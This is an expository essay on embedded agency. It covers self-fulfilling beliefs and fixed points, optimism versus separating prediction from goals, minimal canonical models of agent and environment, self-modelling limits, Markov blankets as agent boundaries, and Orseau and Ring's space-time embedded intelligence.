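Whether the runner is deluded depends on what the belief can bring about. If t is the probability that the runner trains, the chance of winning is

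P(win) = 0.04 + 0.32t

If the belief about training is self-fulfilling, the runner can accurately estimate the chance of winning at anything from 4 to 36 per cent. A runner who raises their estimate from 12 to 36 per cent, and trains as a result, has become more optimistic without making a mistake.

If the runner instead fixes the chance of winning at 50 per cent, no amount of training makes this belief consistent with the others, so another belief has to change. The runner may develop a delusion about influence, believing that training gives a 50 per cent chance of winning. The runner could also keep the figure of 36 per cent and wrongly believe that the favourite is injured. Ngo warns that goals fixed too high can spread falsehoods through an agent's beliefs in this way.

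The limit can be wrong from the start if the 36 per cent figure comes from watching other people. Fast runners may be more likely to train, and a month's training might raise this runner's chance only to 10 per cent. The expectation of 36 per cent would then seem achievable but be false. To find the real limit, the runner has to treat training as an intervention.

Ngo proposes replacing the fixed goal with a "drive" that pulls the belief upwards while evidence holds other beliefs in place. Evidence constrains the 36 and 4 per cent figures but not the belief about training, because any value of that belief makes itself true. A weak drive can therefore pull it close to 1 while barely changing the others. Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limiting case in which drives are vanishingly weak compared with evidence. He has not yet formalised this, and is unsure whether such an agent could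 leave a poor equilibrium for a better one.

An agent may also set the limit too low and never discover its mistake. Demski shows why by asking how a robot could learn that its beliefs control the motor. The robot sees only whether the motor runs, never what would have happened if it had believed something else. Suppose it divides its weight between the true response, 3p² − 2p³, and a false hypothesis that the motor runs with probability p/2. If the false hypothesis has more than 20 per cent of the weight, the only fixed point of the combined model is 0. The robot then believes that the motor will not run, and it does not, as both hypotheses predicted with certainty.

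Like the agent that stayed on the shore, the robot never finds out that it is wrong. Demski expects learning to work better for stable fixed points. If the robot came to believe that the motor would run with 90 per cent probability, the motor would run 97 per cent of the time, and hypotheses that predicted more running would gain weight. But a stable fixed point may be bad, and the robot's belief still has to get close enough to it for the evidence to appear.

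### Why beliefs and goals might be kept separate

Demski is sceptical of using optimism to move an agent away from bad fixed points. In his example, a news network's forecasts of bank runs encourage more of them, and about 5 per cent more happen than the network predicts. Honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and bank runs keep increasing. The network's executives ask for forecasts 10 per cent below the honest figure. This may help for a while, but the published numbers are no longer calibrated probabilities, and viewers who notice the policy can adjust them back up.

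An agent that biases its own beliefs faces a similar problem, because it uses the same beliefs for other decisions. Kulveit expects a mind built on active inference to do some wishful thinking by default. For example, someone who hopes to meet a friend may more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. *Separating prediction from goal seeking* (2026) adds that a mind can avoid imagining a bad future by treating it as improbable, which leaves it unprepared if that future arrives. The essay recommends predicting without regard to one's wishes and then choosing only what to do now. The essay describes its evidence as mostly informal observation of people, which gives little indication of how large the effect is or whether it would occur in other predictors.

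Active inference does have an advantage, because biasing beliefs towards success can make good fixed points stable and therefore easier to learn. Demski notes that a designer could instead bias the actuator, which would shift the agent's actions towards better outcomes and leave its beliefs unbiased. But the actuator would then need information about which outcomes are better, and it might as well use that information to choose the best action. This would restore the usual division between a part that predicts and a part that decides.

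Goals can influence a forecast even when an agent keeps its beliefs and goals separate. When several forecasts would be accurate, the agent cannot use evidence to choose between them. *When wishful thinking works* recommends choosing the one with the highest expected utility, as *FixDT* does. With f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, an agent that wants the event to happen can believe that it will and be right. The runner who wants a 50 per cent chance of winning cannot believe in that chance and be right, and under this rule would settle for 36 per cent.

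Ngo objects that this method requires the agent to find and compare every fixed point, which may take far too much computation. He also argues that choosing the best option this way brings back the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent misjudges an action because it is certain that it won't take it. His drives would avoid comparing all the fixed points, but unless they were vanishingly weak, they would let the agent's goals slightly distort its other beliefs.

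## How much of the agent and its boundary the model has to represent

A model of the whole world, including the agent, would leave out nothing that could mislead the agent, but an agent inside the world has limited room for a model. How much of a model it needs depends on what the model has to predict. Baltieri and colleagues measure this for the environment, the agent, and the two together.

### The smallest model for each task

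Their method sorts histories into states. Two histories belong to the same state if the model has to make exactly the same predictions after both. The three models make different predictions:

environment: P(future observations | future actions, h)
agent: P(future actions | future observations, h)
joint: P(future actions and observations | h)

Baltieri and colleagues call the states, together with the rules for moving between them, a canonical model. It is the smallest model that predicts as well as the full history would and in which each new action and observation determine the next state. The environment model has to predict correctly for any sequence of actions it might be given, whereas the joint model only has to predict what the agent and environment do together.

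Their example with the hidden bit, which one action resets and the other holds, shows how much this matters. Suppose the noisy reading is correct 80 per cent of the time. If p is the probability that the bit is 1, then after a hold the next reading is 1 with probability

0.2 + 0.6p

While the agent holds the bit, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Starting from even odds, one, two and three such readings give odds of 4, 16 and 64, and further readings raise the odds without limit. Each value leads to a different forecast, so the environment model needs infinitely many states.

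The controller in the example resets the bit and then holds it once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds the bit once more before resetting. The joint model needs only five states:

| Controller's next action | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Irrelevant | 0.5 |
| First hold | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| First hold | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Second hold | 0.94 | 0.76 |
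| Second hold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bit's value doesn't matter before a reset because a coin toss is about to replace it. The agent model needs three states, one for each stage of the controller's routine.

The contrast between five and infinity exaggerates the practical difference. A model could track the difference between the counts of the two kinds of reading since the last reset, capped at five in either direction. It would need 11 states, and over a long run of holds its forecast would nearly always be within one percentage point of the correct one.

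### What the restricted model leaves out

Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model that covers only what the coupled system can produce. An action is "supported" after history h if the joint model gives it a probability above zero. For a supported action, the restricted model's estimate is

P(o | h a) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h)

For any other action, it outputs a failure symbol at that step and every later step. All histories that contain a failure share a single state, called the sink.

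The joint model determines this restricted model. If two histories have the same joint state, each future sequence of actions and observations has the same probability after both. The same actions are therefore supported, and the division gives the same estimates. This also holds at each later step, so the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. In the example it has six states: the five in the table and the sink.

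The joint model does not determine the unrestricted environment model in this way. Suppose the controller holds the bit once, sees a 0 and is about to reset. The probability that the bit is 1 is 0.5 or 0.06, depending on the reading before the hold. The joint model treats the two histories as the same, because the reset makes the difference irrelevant. But if the controller held the bit again instead of resetting it, the next reading would be 1 with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

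An agent choosing between actions needs this missing information. The controller is deterministic, so it takes only one action in each state. An agent that used the restricted model to decide whether to hold or reset would get an estimate for one action and a failure symbol for the other. The symbol at least shows that there is no estimate. A neural network trained on the same histories would output a probability even for the action the controller never takes in that state, but nothing in its training would make that probability right.

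Random exploration would supply the missing estimates, but it would also make the model larger. If the controller took the other action one time in a thousand in every state, every action would be supported and any run of holds could occur. The restricted model would then need as many states as the unrestricted one. The joint model, which was small only because the controller's behaviour was so limited, would also need infinitely many states.

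This matters for researchers who examine an AI system's internal states to work out what it has learned. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from an agent's own runs may describe how the agent and environment behave together, rather than how the environment would respond to other actions. The agents in Richens and colleagues' extraction theorem could pursue many goals, whereas this controller has a single routine.

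### Why an agent cannot contain a complete copy of itself

Even the unrestricted environment model omits the agent's workings. An agent that has to know anything else cannot also store a complete record of them. A memory of N bits has 2ᴺ possible states, so an exact record of its current state generally takes all N bits. A record that filled only part of the memory would also have to contain a record of itself, and so on.

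An agent can, however, contain its own program. A quine is a program that reproduces its own source code by storing a piece of text once and using it both as instructions and as data. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique in the five-and-ten problem to let the agent and its world refer to each other's code. Working out what its program will do is harder for the agent. If it tries to find its next decision by simulating itself in full, it must also simulate that simulation, and so on without end.

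Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about the world. An agent much smaller than its world might know the exact laws of physics and the initial conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) helps to separate limits on memory from limits on computation. It treats the environment as a universal computer that also runs the agent, and measures the complexity of the agent's behaviour by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, alternating between two actions for a million steps is very simple. A short description may therefore fit in the agent's memory even when the history it describes does not, but the agent still has to compute what follows from it.

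More memory and computing power would not help when the world reacts to a model by making it false, as with a forecast that has no fixed point. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road differently.

Agents with limited memory have to use high-level models, which describe the world in terms of objects like tables and chairs. A person can predict that they will have coffee tomorrow without modelling any neurons. Demski and Garrabrant note that models at different levels may contradict each other, and that standard probability theory provides little guidance on how to move between them.

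Demski and Garrabrant also discuss Bensinger's proposal that an agent keep its introspective knowledge separate from its hypotheses about the universe and link the two with a "bridging hypothesis". Such a hypothesis might identify the agent's thoughts with the activity of a particular computer. AIXI lacked this link when it considered dropping an anvil on itself. They are unsure that this is the right structure, and remark that it is not how we imagine babies learning.

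### Modelling the boundary instead of the interior

An agent may be able to predict its influence without modelling its interior, provided that the interior affects the world only through a few variables. Judea Pearl's concept of a Markov blanket makes this precise. The variables b are a Markov blanket for the interior z if, once b is known, z and the rest of the world s give no further information about each other:

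P(s, z | b) = P(s | b) · P(z | b)

In a causal diagram, the blanket consists of the direct causes of z, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects.

For example, a thermostat stores an estimate of whether the room is cold, based on a noisy sensor reading. The heater comes on if the estimate is "cold" or if someone presses a button on the wall. The blanket around the estimate is the reading, the heater and the button. If you know all three, learning that a window is open doesn't help you infer the estimate.

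The button belongs in the blanket even though it has no effect on the estimate. Suppose that, given the reading, the estimate is equally likely to be "cold" or "warm", and that someone presses the button half the time. If the heater is on, the probability that the estimate is "cold" is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. If you also learn that nobody pressed the button, the probability rises to 1. If a model included only the sensor and the heater, the boundary would be in the wrong place, because the button is a side channel through which people in the room can alter the thermostat's action.

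The blanket also has to cover the whole sequence of events. If the thermostat averages its readings over an hour, the full record of readings separates that average from the room's earlier temperatures, but the current reading alone does not. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) therefore defines blankets for paths through time.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes simple cases in which the blanket divides into observations, which affect the interior, and actions, which affect the world. In these cases, two systems whose blankets follow the same path have the same effect on the world, whatever is inside them. A robot with four actions and eight observations has 32 combinations to consider at each step, while a gigabyte of internal memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states.

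Predicting which actions the agent will take may require much more. The controller with the hidden bit has three memory states, and its canonical agent model also needs three, so modelling the boundary takes as many states as modelling the whole controller. If the controller also had a clock that never affected its actions, the agent model could omit the clock. An exact model of the boundary can omit only internal details that don't affect the agent's actions, so an agent that needs a smaller model of itself has to use an approximate one.

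Beck and Ramstead classify systems by the probabilities of the paths their blankets follow, and note that this makes the classification specific to an environment. When the blanket consists of actions and observations, a joint model predicts those same probabilities, so neither the classification nor the model settles how a system would respond outside that environment. For example, two robots that have always behaved alike in one building may respond differently to something that neither has met there.

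### Finding the boundary

These savings are available only to an agent that knows where its boundary is. A Markov blanket is not enough to locate that boundary, because a system can contain many blankets. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that a blanket indicates only one possible way of dividing a system in two. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the novel conclusions theorists draw from blankets may depend mostly on additional premises.

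Rocks are a common counterexample to the idea that having a Markov blanket makes something an agent. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, an essay on active inference, points out that a rock has a clear boundary, which usually lasts longer than a living thing's. The essay considers defining agents as systems that exchange a moderate amount of information with the world, more than a rock but less than pure noise, but suggests that a sharp dividing line may not do agency justice. A commenter replied that a hammer blow destroys a rock's blanket, while an injured person acts to keep theirs intact. This objection matters less to a designer who already knows which system is the agent and only needs to decide which variables to model.

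Movement is a more serious problem for that designer. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat about purely physical models, which have variables for what is happening at each place and time. A fixed set of these variables can surround an agent that stays still or moves predictably. But suppose a robot turns left at a green light and right at a red one. A set drawn around both routes also encloses the route the robot doesn't take, and a set drawn around one route misses the robot when it takes the other. Someone could add a variable that represents the robot wherever it goes, but they would first have to identify the robot by other means.

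A commenter objected that a blanket need not be a fixed set of places. It could be made of quantities such as the temperature of the robot's surface, wherever that surface is. The author agreed and added a note that the argument had assumed too close a link between blankets and the underlying causal model. But without that link, it is unclear which parts of the blanket are inputs and which are outputs. An agent needs that distinction to predict what its actions would cause, and a set of variables that only separates inside from outside statistically does not provide it. Another commenter suggested building a high-level causal model in which each intervention corresponds to an intervention in the physical model.

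Beck and Ramstead label each small part of a system as environment, boundary or interior, and let the labels change over time so that the boundary can move. Their algorithm infers the labels from data and favours divisions that make the overall behaviour simple to describe. They report that it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging metal balls. None of these systems chooses between actions, so the tests do not show that the method would find the boundary an agent needs for planning.

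A moving boundary also needs some principle that makes it the boundary of one continuing thing. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) examines an earlier method by Friston, which finds blankets in a simulation of moving particles. If A is the matrix that records which particles influence which, the method uses

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

The three terms correspond to the causes, the effects and the other causes of those effects in Pearl's definition. The method calculates a new blanket at each moment but gives no reason to treat successive blankets as belonging to the same entity. It also doesn't specify what happens if two blankets collide.

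Sometimes the choice of boundary depends on the task. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) asks where the boundary lies when a skilled craftsman uses specialised tools. If the hammer counts as part of the craftsman, the action is the blow, and a loose hammer head interferes with it. If the hammer counts as part of the environment, the action is the movement of the hand, and the loose head affects how the environment responds. Either model can predict the blow correctly, as long as it includes the loose head.

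### An agent with no fixed boundary

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. First, they extend their earlier setup, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program, so that it can also rewrite the agent's memory. They call this agent space-embedded. They then remove the separate device that runs the program and let the environment compute the agent too, which makes it space-time-embedded. The agent now has only as much memory and computing time as the environment provides.

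Let xₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of a history of such contents is

V(x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ u(x₁ … xₜ) + V(x₁ … xₜ) ], summed over xₜ

Here ρ is a model of the world, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The formula contains no separate actions or percepts. The only choice is the initial program x₁, which has a fixed maximum length in bits, and the best agent is the program with the highest value.

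Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial block is the one whose heart survives longest on average. Once the game begins, the boundary between the block and its surroundings may blur or disappear, and the heart may drift away from its original cells. From then on, xₜ is just the part of the world the utility function evaluates.

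An agent in such a world changes it by computing, so predicting the consequences of its own actions involves predicting its own computation. Orseau and Ring do not have to specify how the agent should do this, because their definition selects whichever program does best, whether it models itself in detail, roughly or not at all. If a simple wall of cells protects the heart better than a program that predicts gliders, the wall is the better agent. The definition therefore sets a standard for how much self-modelling is worthwhile, but provides no way to find out without evaluating the candidate programs.

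Even that standard depends on which worlds have high probability under ρ. Orseau and Ring note that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any given agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who considers the world from outside and chooses an agent to put in it. An embedded agent cannot make that choice from outside its world. Orseau and Ring recognise that the programmers who choose x₁ are part of the environment, but their formula does not describe how those programmers should reason.

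An agent that has to reason from inside its environment may face a further problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, agree that the framework fits the real world better than the traditional one. But they show that in one model based on formal logic, an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment can put off an important task forever, because each version can reason that a later one will do it.

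Wyeth and Hutter criticise this framework for its lack of assumptions, which also makes delusions about influence hard to define because the framework doesn't separate actions from percepts. Orseau and Ring concede that hiding the interaction loop makes it harder to reason about what an agent does, and that this might be a step backwards for narrow AI. To ask whether a program in their world misjudges an action, we must first decide which changes in its cells count as its actions.
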